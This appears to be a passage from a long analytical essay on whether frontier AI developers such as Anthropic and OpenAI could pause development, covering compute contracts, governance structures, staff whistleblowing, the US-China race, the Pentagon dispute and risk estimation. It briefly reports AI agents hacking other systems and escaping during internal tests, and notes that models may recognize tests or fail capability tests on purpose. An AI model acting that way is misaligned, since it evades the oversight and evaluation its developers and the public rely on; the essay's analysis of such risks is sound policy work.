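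Anthropic can clearly afford a delay of six weeks. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in cash when the company filed its prospectus, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from selling shares in November. Together that is almost $250 billion, minus whatever it has spent since. If the $895 billion fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe $7.5 billion a month, and its cash would cover 33 months of payments with no sales at all. The real payments probably start lower and rise, and Anthropic also has wages and other bills to pay. A two-year delay would be much harder to afford, because customers would leave while the rent kept rising.

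### Suppliers, shareholders and staff

Some of the companies that collect the rent also lend to Anthropic and own part of it. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of rent as notes, which are promises to pay later. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) explains that Anthropic can use the notes only for rent and receives no cash for them. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of rent left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56 billion. According to Zinner, Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on November 20.

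Google and Amazon have promised Anthropic money that it can draw only after reaching certain milestones, which for Google can include revenue targets. After Google bought shares in November, $10 billion of its conditional funding remained. A long delay that hurt sales could therefore cost Anthropic financing when it had less revenue.

The contracts create pressure to keep revenue growing, which leaves room to delay one model but makes stopping for good much harder. A lease obliges Anthropic to pay for chips, but it can pay with money from existing models while it uses some of the chips for safety tests. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, therefore goes a little too far when it concludes that the contracts are based on the assumption that nobody will ever stop development.

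The share price creates a similar pressure. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, $965 billion in May and $1.5 trillion at its public offering in November. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites an estimate by the data firm PitchBook that the company's valuation made sense only if revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the present rate. If a delay made investors doubt that growth and the shares fell by 1%, shareholders would lose $15 billion, nearly three times the company's monthly revenue. Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million shares, worth around $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which weakens their incentive to protect the share price but doesn't remove it. An ordinary employee has far less money at stake, but the shares may be most of what that employee owns.

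According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without this. But automated research is also the work that a developer worried about losing control would most want to interrupt.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that nobody at a company in this position can really stop the next training run. It lists three findings that would prove it wrong, the strongest being a case in which Anthropic delayed something material after going public and told its shareholders why. Anthropic's November delay was such a case, so the claim was too strong as stated. But Anthropic could afford that delay, and its management chose it freely, so nobody yet knows what would happen if the trustees or directors wanted a delay that management opposed.

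The essay argues more convincingly that customers and investors reward caution they can see, such as a public refusal to sell, but can't reward a decision inside a laboratory that they never hear about. SaferAI, an organization that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, while the company's valuation kept climbing. Anthropic announced its November delay, so it could hope for some credit. The pressure to go ahead is probably strongest in decisions that outsiders never learn about.

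### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Companies have tried several legal devices to protect a decision to stop. They differ a good deal in how directly they work.

| Device | Power over a release | Who can overrule or undo it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation status, at both companies | None directly, but directors may put safety ahead of profit | Directors and stockholders, by changing the charter | No publicly known case in which it decided a release |
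| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chooses and removes most directors, who can order a stop | The founders and employees acting together | Has chosen directors, with no publicly known stop |
| Anthropic's founders' share | Helps choose the other directors and keeps investors from taking control | Lapses once fewer than three founders remain for 90 days | In force since the November offering |
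| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints every director | State attorneys general can enforce or renegotiate its terms | An earlier nonprofit board fired the chief executive, who came back |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can veto safety-related decisions | The Foundation's directors, who choose its members | No publicly known veto |

Benefit corporation status allows Anthropic's directors to put safety ahead of profit but does not require them to. If they gave up $5 billion of sales to make a model safer, stockholders would find it hard to sue them for neglecting profit. But the directors could also decide, after weighing everyone's interests, to release the model. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance those interests, and in a listed company of Anthropic's size they must own at least $2 million of its shares. People harmed by the model cannot sue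 to enforce that duty. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will ask investors for patience during its first years on the stock market while it spends billions of dollars. Directors can make that request under the company's legal form, but shareholders remain free to sell.

Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it created the trust because benefit corporation status lets directors consider the public but does not make them answer to it. The trust has five seats for people with no financial interest in the company, who choose their own successors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four members in October: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the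 former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not one devoted to AI safety.

The trustees can't cancel a release themselves. They would have to persuade or replace the directors they had chosen, and those directors would then have to outvote the others. The trust receives advance notice of some important actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, so that it has time to persuade or replace directors. A revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy this year also lets it demand an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. These powers help the trust find out about a danger, but *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* is right that they mostly concern models that already exist.

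The trust has also been slow to use the power it does have. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for the trust to choose one of five directors at first and a majority later. The trust got its majority in April 2026 and lost it the next month, when one of its four directors resigned. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found the seat still empty on October 7. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. The chief executive breaks ties, so while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Amodei could have won a vote against all of the trust's directors if the other two directors chosen by stockholders backed him and he had no conflict of interest.

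Outsiders have long doubted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could survive a serious conflict. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it and that Anthropic had not published the details. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the majority they would need rose from 75% to 85% of the voting stock. Anthropic has since filed the trust agreement with its prospectus, so outsiders can now check the terms.

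The public offering then changed who has the votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Public shareholders therefore can't outvote the founders on these matters. Lichtenberg notes, however, that if most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. Outside investors would then have a real say over those directors, and the founders might well disagree about whether to stop.

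Employees also get a special class of stock that has no financial value and lets them vote on only a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes it as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Rijo notes that employees lose it if they join a competitor. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

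This arrangement protects a decision to stop from investors very well. If Amodei wants to delay a model, no fund manager can vote him out for it. It offers much less protection against founders who want to go ahead, since they could overrule the trust with the help of employees who own shares and whose work the trust would be interrupting. Employees might well side with the trust, and nearly a tenth of them signed the July letter about pacing AI. But the structure depends on them doing so when they would have the most to lose. Once enough founders have left, their share will lapse and the trust will be freer to act.

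### OpenAI's foundation and the crisis of 2023

OpenAI's current structure gives its nonprofit more power, at least on paper. When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the right to appoint every director (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions, which is the most direct power over a release that anyone outside management has at either company.

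The main weakness is that nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. A director who has just approved a budget that depends on a new model may have to judge whether the model is too dangerous to release. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, says Altman selected the current board. Fried also thinks OpenAI might ask the state attorneys general to loosen the 2025 terms if those terms made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

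OpenAI's nonprofit directors have used their power once in a serious dispute. On November 17, 2023, they fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Investors had no vote. But nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's biggest investor, and within five days the board agreed to take him back. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

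The employees had several possible motives. The board never explained itself well, and many employees trusted Altman. They also had money at stake. Bloomberg had reported a month earlier that OpenAI was discussing a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. If everyone had moved to Microsoft, those shares would have become almost worthless, so carrying out the threat would have cost the employees money. The threat worked because it would have left the board with nothing to govern.

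It is also unclear how much the dispute was about safety. Gioino writes that safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason for the firing. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, a review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. The crisis is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a board blocked one dangerous model and explained why, but it strongly suggests that a board's legal right to remove the chief executive gives it little power if the staff can take the company's knowledge elsewhere.

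*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compares the crisis at OpenAI to a dispute between Unilever and the directors of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it gave independent directors the power to override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever investments. Unilever then gave the Israeli company permanent rights, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent. Likewise, after the crisis at OpenAI, Altman was still in charge and fewer board members shared the directors' concerns.

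Fried prefers Anthropic's trust because investors could abolish it by a large majority, which should discourage trustees from picking fights they would lose. Fried was speaking in June, before the founders received their controlling share. This reasoning makes sense if the main danger is reckless trustees, but if it is a reckless release, trustees who back down whenever the owners object are least useful when the release is worth most. Directors probably need to win over staff before a crisis. A board that published its conditions for stopping a model a year in advance would have a better chance of keeping its employees than one that surprised them with the decision.

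### Whether staff can speak

A committee can't veto a release over a danger it doesn't know about, so it depends on employees to report problems, and sometimes on outsiders who hear from those employees. OpenAI has twice faced accusations that it made such reporting harder.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticize it, or they could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at the company, declined to sign and expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. For most people, that would be a lot to give up for the freedom to warn others.

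Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' shares. OpenAI dropped the practice and released most former employees from their promises. The clause could discourage people from speaking even if nobody lost any shares, because they would have had to consider the risk. The episode also shows how equity can affect safety decisions in ways unrelated to the share price.

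The dismissals of October 2026 are harder to judge. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside group that had examined the July breach. He answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

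A frontier developer needs rules about secrets, since a careless message could help a thief steal a model or a rival copy a method. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what permission they had. But an engineer who sees three safety researchers lose their jobs after a dispute about talking to an evaluator may decide to say less, even if OpenAI was justified. OpenAI could limit the damage by writing down what staff may tell evaluators without asking first, and by letting somebody outside management hear appeals.

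### Independence or dependence

Supporters of commercial success argue that revenue makes a developer freer to be careful. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract when it refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. The contract was worth about 0.3% of a year's revenue at the company's present rate. A startup with one big government customer might have had to give in. Revenue also pays for safety researchers and the computing that they and monitoring systems use. A company with $250 billion can afford to discard a bad training run. Profit from existing products would make it less dependent on investors' enthusiasm for the next product.

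Critics answer that the money comes with obligations. Anthropic's cash covers less than a third of its stated commitments, and it has to earn the rest from customers who expect better models. If it had stopped training in 2023, it would have disappointed some investors and a few thousand customers. If it stopped now for several years, it might not be able to pay Broadcom, Google and Amazon, and its failure could hurt the companies that lent it money and built data centers for it. Those companies would have good reason to press it to continue, even without a vote.

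The two arguments are mostly about different kinds of money. Revenue that a company has saved gives it room to wait, but commitments to spend future revenue take that room away. Anthropic has a lot of saved revenue and large spending commitments, so it can easily pay for a pause of a few weeks but would struggle to survive one of a few years. On this view, a developer often gives up its freedom to stop when it signs a computing contract, long before any dangerous model exists. Yet the safety policies at both companies concentrate on training and release, and treat such contracts as ordinary business.

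A developer that wanted to keep the option to stop could negotiate for the right to rent its chips to others during a pause, or for revenue targets that move back when it delays a model for safety. Suppliers would charge for such terms, so the company would learn roughly how much it costs to be able to stop. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements, including Google's revenue targets, so investors can't tell how much freedom it has kept.

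## What the national interest asks of a developer

A government can press a developer harder than suppliers or shareholders can. It buys AI for its agencies, sets export rules and can threaten to compel a company to work for it. In early 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for limiting what the military could do with its models. In June it made the company restrict access to two of its models. Officials cited national security both times. Much of this pressure is based on the belief that American developers must stay ahead of China's.

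### The argument for staying ahead of China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to automate AI research within a few years and then squeeze decades of progress in weapons and other technology into a much shorter time. A lead of a year or two in AI could then be worth as much as a lead of twenty or thirty years in ordinary military technology. His example was the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with that kind of advantage routed one of the world's largest armies and lost few soldiers.

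An economic lead would add to the military one. If AI raised one country's growth to 10% a year while a rival of equal size kept growing at 2%, the first country's economy would be more than twice the size of the rival's after ten years. It could outspend the rival on weapons, chips and research without straining its budget.

Aschenbrenner also expected a long lead to make AI safer. A country two years ahead can spend six months on alignment and still be in front, which is impossible with a lead of only two months. So he wanted developers to hurry partly so that they could slow down later, near the most dangerous point.

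American officials now use a simpler form of the argument. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed in June, opens by crediting the country's lead to its talent and its refusal to burden the industry with regulation. Trump had shelved an earlier draft in May because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (quoted in binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Axios reports that policymakers and AI companies both fear that China would take the frontier if only the United States slowed down.

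Anthropic accepts part of this. According to Nolan, its prospectus warned that authoritarian governments could use AI to create high-tech surveillance states, and said the company would work with free societies to prevent that. This commitment helps explain why a company so worried about AI sells it to the military.

### How a race could backfire

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, also starts from the premise that superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage, but points out that China can see this too. If China saw that the United States was about to build superintelligence, it would expect either to fall under American domination or to suffer when the Americans lost control of their system. Either prospect would give it a reason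 to stop the project.

The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A rival might first spy on the project, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run, and finally attack power plants or the data centers themselves. Large data centers are easy to find and hard to defend. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They still want the United States to compete, for example by making more of its own chips, and to keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

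The warning about sabotage is more convincing than the claim that the threat of sabotage will keep the peace. Satellite images can show a state where a data center is, but not how close the model inside is to superintelligence. The state might therefore attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one, and an attack on American soil could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

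Theft is a more immediate problem. If a spy copies the weights of the leading American model for China, China gets an equally good model from years of American work. Anthropic does not promise to secure even its most dangerous models against most states. Anyone who takes the China argument seriously should want developers to delay such a model until it is secure, since a fast developer with weak security helps China as well as the United States.

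A race can also produce a system that its builders can't control, which would harm the winner along with everyone else. Axios reports that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the present race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The United States began that project for fear of a German bomb, and continued it after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. Saunders's rule that developers should check whether a race is real applies to governments too.

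How much risk is worth taking to stay ahead depends on how bad it would be to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hurrying would cut the chance that China gets superintelligence first from 20% to 10%, but would raise the chance of a global catastrophe from 5% to 8%. Because the first risk falls by ten percentage points and the second rises by three, hurrying makes sense only if a Chinese victory would be at least 30% as bad as the catastrophe. If hasty security let thieves undo half of that ten-point reduction, a Chinese victory would have to be at least 60% as bad. Somebody who expects a Chinese victory to bring a permanent worldwide dictatorship might still accept that trade, but somebody who expects the United States to lose only influence and export markets should not.

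### How large the lead is

The best Chinese model that anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated this from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The research group Epoch AI found a longer gap for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

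The gap in computing is much wider. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its chips use more energy for the same work.

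| Measure | China's position | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| General ability of the best downloadable model | About 3 months behind | Models that companies on either side have not released |
| Hacking ability of the best downloadable models | 6 to 7 months behind | The same, and how well defenders have prepared |
| Computing at one of the largest sites | About 7% of the largest American site | Other sites, and chips rented abroad |

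The measures differ because a developer close behind the leader needs less computing power to reach the same score. It already knows what is possible, can read published methods, and can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model. Comparing public models also understates the American lead, since it leaves out systems that companies use internally or share only with chosen customers.

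Computing power is a better guide to what a country can do next. A training run that took three months at Colossus 2 would take about three and a half years at the Chinese site. Computing power also limits how many copies of a model a country can run. If Colossus 2 could run 100,000 AI researchers at once, the Chinese site could run 7,000. A three-month lead could therefore grow quickly if AI takes over most AI research.

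The two gaps allow very different amounts of time for caution. If every American developer stopped for three months and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the best Chinese model would match today's best public American ones. Catching up would probably take longer in practice, because a developer that learns by copying slows down when it has nothing new to copy. In computing, the Chinese site would need almost four years to match Colossus 2's current capacity if it doubled its own every year, and about two and a half if it tripled it. Which gap matters more depends on whether the most dangerous systems will need giant data centers, and nobody knows that yet.

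Neither gap does much to justify one company's refusal to wait. If Anthropic delays a model by six weeks, OpenAI and Google keep working, and the US lead over China hardly changes unless Anthropic was far ahead of both. Competition with China is mainly a reason against all American developers pausing at once. A company that cites China to explain why it can't slow down alone is mostly protecting its position against other American companies.

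For misuse, the shorter gap is the one to plan around, because anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. With a gap of six to seven months, an open model would have had similar hacking abilities by October or November, so the owners of vulnerable software had about that long to repair it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

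American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without a human deciding to. The Pentagon granted the company a top secret clearance with those limits in place. In fall 2025, it asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

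*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the dispute. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that these concerns were "understandable", but gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products might endanger military systems. Or the government might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to the military and the other as essential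 to it.

Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to defense. In March Hegseth formally designated the company under two laws, and the two designations fared differently in court.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them on August 27, along with the wider bans, as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government's only justification was a four-page memo that an official wrote after Trump and Hegseth announced the bans. In it, the official warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the company could not see, change or switch off a model once it was on military systems. The day after the designation, the same official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to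 a deal. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier at any time.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, says this designation rests on a broader law from 2018. The majority read "manipulate" in that law to mean only arranging or controlling a product, so Anthropic could count as a risk without a bad motive. The court gave weight to the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had answered that it had no remote switch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the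 court's reply that the military can't use AI that stays "trapped in amber". The Pentagon will need new versions, all trained by Anthropic.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law for deliberate subversion by deception, not for a supplier that openly enforces its contract. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying the secretary and risking the label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled on the request by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings before.

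For other developers, the size of the penalty may matter more than the legal reasoning. The contract Anthropic lost was worth at most $200 million. But Lin's order cites unrebutted evidence that the full set of measures would have cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because many of its customers also work for the military. A company deciding whether to refuse the Pentagon has to consider that it could lose business from military contractors as well as its own contract.

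### Orders to hold back

The June 2 executive order asked for much less than the Pentagon had. It told officials to design a voluntary system by August 1. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, developers could use the system to ask whether an upcoming model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model" and let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the draft Trump rejected had allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence* quotes a clause saying that the order does not authorize mandatory licenses for new models.

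Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to impose a license requirement anyway. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a June 12 letter that required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to press reports, a US company had warned officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use their full hacking ability. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

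On June 26 the Commerce Department let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. The same day, another developer released its new models to a small group first, at the government's request. Complying was formally voluntary, but the company had just seen the government shut down a rival's products. The department withdrew the controls on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*). It did so after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

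The government may have been right about the danger, and the controls led to better safeguards within three weeks, but it chose a poor method. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and had said in three advisory opinions that using software remotely is not an export. A letter to one company also gives other developers no threshold to plan around. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

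After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, members of Congress introduced a narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). OpenAI has since given itself that ability over its research models, so the law would matter most for companies that have not. Even under the law, companies could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It calls on developers to negotiate a common pace that outsiders could verify, because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act.

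Europe has less reason to protect an American lead. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of December 4, said the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly this month, after both disclosed that their AI agents had hacked other systems during tests. Since August the commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). At Anthropic's latest rate of revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion, ten times the value of the Pentagon contract it lost.

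The Next Web also reports that some lawyers think a research exemption puts these tests outside European law. If they are right, the commission can police a model's release but not the internal testing in which both companies' agents escaped. An investigation could still affect that testing, because a developer that wants to sell in Europe has a reason to avoid a second incident.

### When a company may refuse its government

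The government's side of the Pentagon dispute rests on democracy. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't build its product into military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but not Amodei. A commander also needs to know before a battle what a system will refuse to do.

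The Pentagon said it didn't want either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out. According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, the Pentagon's spokesman called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and denied any interest in weapons that work without human involvement. If that was true, the limits would have restricted the military little, and the dispute was over who had the authority to set them.

Anthropic's defenders answer that suppliers often turn down work. A chemical company may decline to make an execution drug, even where execution is legal. The defenders also argue that "lawful" is a weak standard for a technology changing faster than the law. And a developer knows its model's faults better than its customers do, they say, so it should be free to say that the model isn't fit for a particular job. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's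 argument that the September ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

Both sides could accept that a company should be free to refuse a use if it says so before the sale, and that it should never secretly weaken or disable something soldiers already depend on. Anthropic's limits were in its contract, it had no technical way to enforce them, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon could fairly ask for assurance about future versions, but it already tests each new version before using it.

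Refusal is a harder question when no other company can take the developer's place. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave the military without AI. But if only one developer had a model that could protect the power grid from an attack, it would in effect set national policy by refusing. So the further ahead a careful developer gets, the weaker its claim to refuse, even though a more powerful model also does more damage in the wrong hands.

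A company has less reason to resist an order to stop than an order to proceed. If officials wrongly make a developer withhold a model, customers lose some months of its benefits, but nobody can undo the deaths if officials wrongly make it supply a weapon that picks the wrong targets. On this view, Anthropic was consistent when it refused an order to remove limits in February and obeyed an order to hold back in June while asking for a better process. But a government can also use the power to stop models to punish a critic, and Lin found that this administration had already punished Anthropic for its speech. A rule that applied to every developer, with a court able to check the technical evidence, would make such abuse harder.

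Supporters of the Pentagon can reply that China's developers can't refuse their government, so China gains an advantage when American developers refuse theirs. This is a serious argument for autonomous weapons, which an enemy might use first, but a poor one for mass surveillance of Americans, because such surveillance is a large part of what people fear from a Chinese victory.

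## Whether the risk can be estimated well enough to decide

Executives at frontier AI developers base their decisions on test results, accounts of what could go wrong and an argument that the remaining danger is acceptable. A regulator that asked for a developer's evidence would find the same material, with no measured probability of disaster.

### How a developer makes an estimate

To estimate a risk, a developer starts with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how its AI could lead to severe harm. For a biological attack, the developer asks who might try, which steps they couldn't manage alone and where the AI could help. It then tests whether the AI can do those steps, often after removing its refusals and giving it better tools, because attackers may find ways to do the same. Next it tests the safeguards, usually by having experts try to get around them. Finally, it combines the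 results into an argument about how much risk remains.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to build a weapon with a model's help. One in ten gets past the safeguards, and one in 100 of those succeeds only because of the model. The expected number of attacks is 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or one per century. If each of the three figures could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is roughly a factor of seven in each direction, so the answer could be from one attack in 15 years to one in 670. A developer whose limit was one attack per century couldn't tell whether it had exceeded that limit.

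Tests can measure how often experts get past the safeguards, but not how many groups will try. Failing a capability test is also weaker evidence than passing one, a problem Collman, Rogero and Brewer discuss in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. A model that passes has the ability, but a model that fails may only have needed better instructions or tools, or may have failed on purpose. Anthropic lists related limits in its August Risk Report, including that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

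Misalignment is harder to break into steps. One of Anthropic's eight claims is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behavior. The company supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause problems, a study of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. It concludes from two of these that such misalignment is "unlikely" and from the other two only that it is "somewhat unlikely".

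Four pieces of moderate evidence can together support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% chance that its model is misaligned, and each piece of evidence is three times as likely if the model is aligned. Four independent pieces reduce the chance to 0.3%. But if all four depend on the same assumption, such as that the model can't recognize a test, together they may be little stronger than one piece, which reduces the chance only to 7.7%.

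### What a safety case contains

A safety case sets out why a developer believes a system is safe enough, so that other people can challenge the reasoning. It specifies the system and its use, how safe the system has to be, the evidence, and the argument that connects the evidence to the conclusion. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each case to a given context, so a case for letting staff use a model doesn't cover releasing it to the public.

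*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the arguments that AI developers typically use. A developer can argue that its model lacks the dangerous ability, that its controls would prevent harm even if the model had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The first argument is the easiest to test, but developers become unable to make it as models improve. OpenAI could not argue that Astra lacked hacking ability, so it had to rely on its safeguards and on the model's good behavior.

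A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case largely as paperwork.

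OpenAI published guidelines for its own safety cases on September 28, 2026, during its second pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because the new and complex behavior that appears at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation.

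The documentation should cover three layers of protection, which 卜 sets out in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

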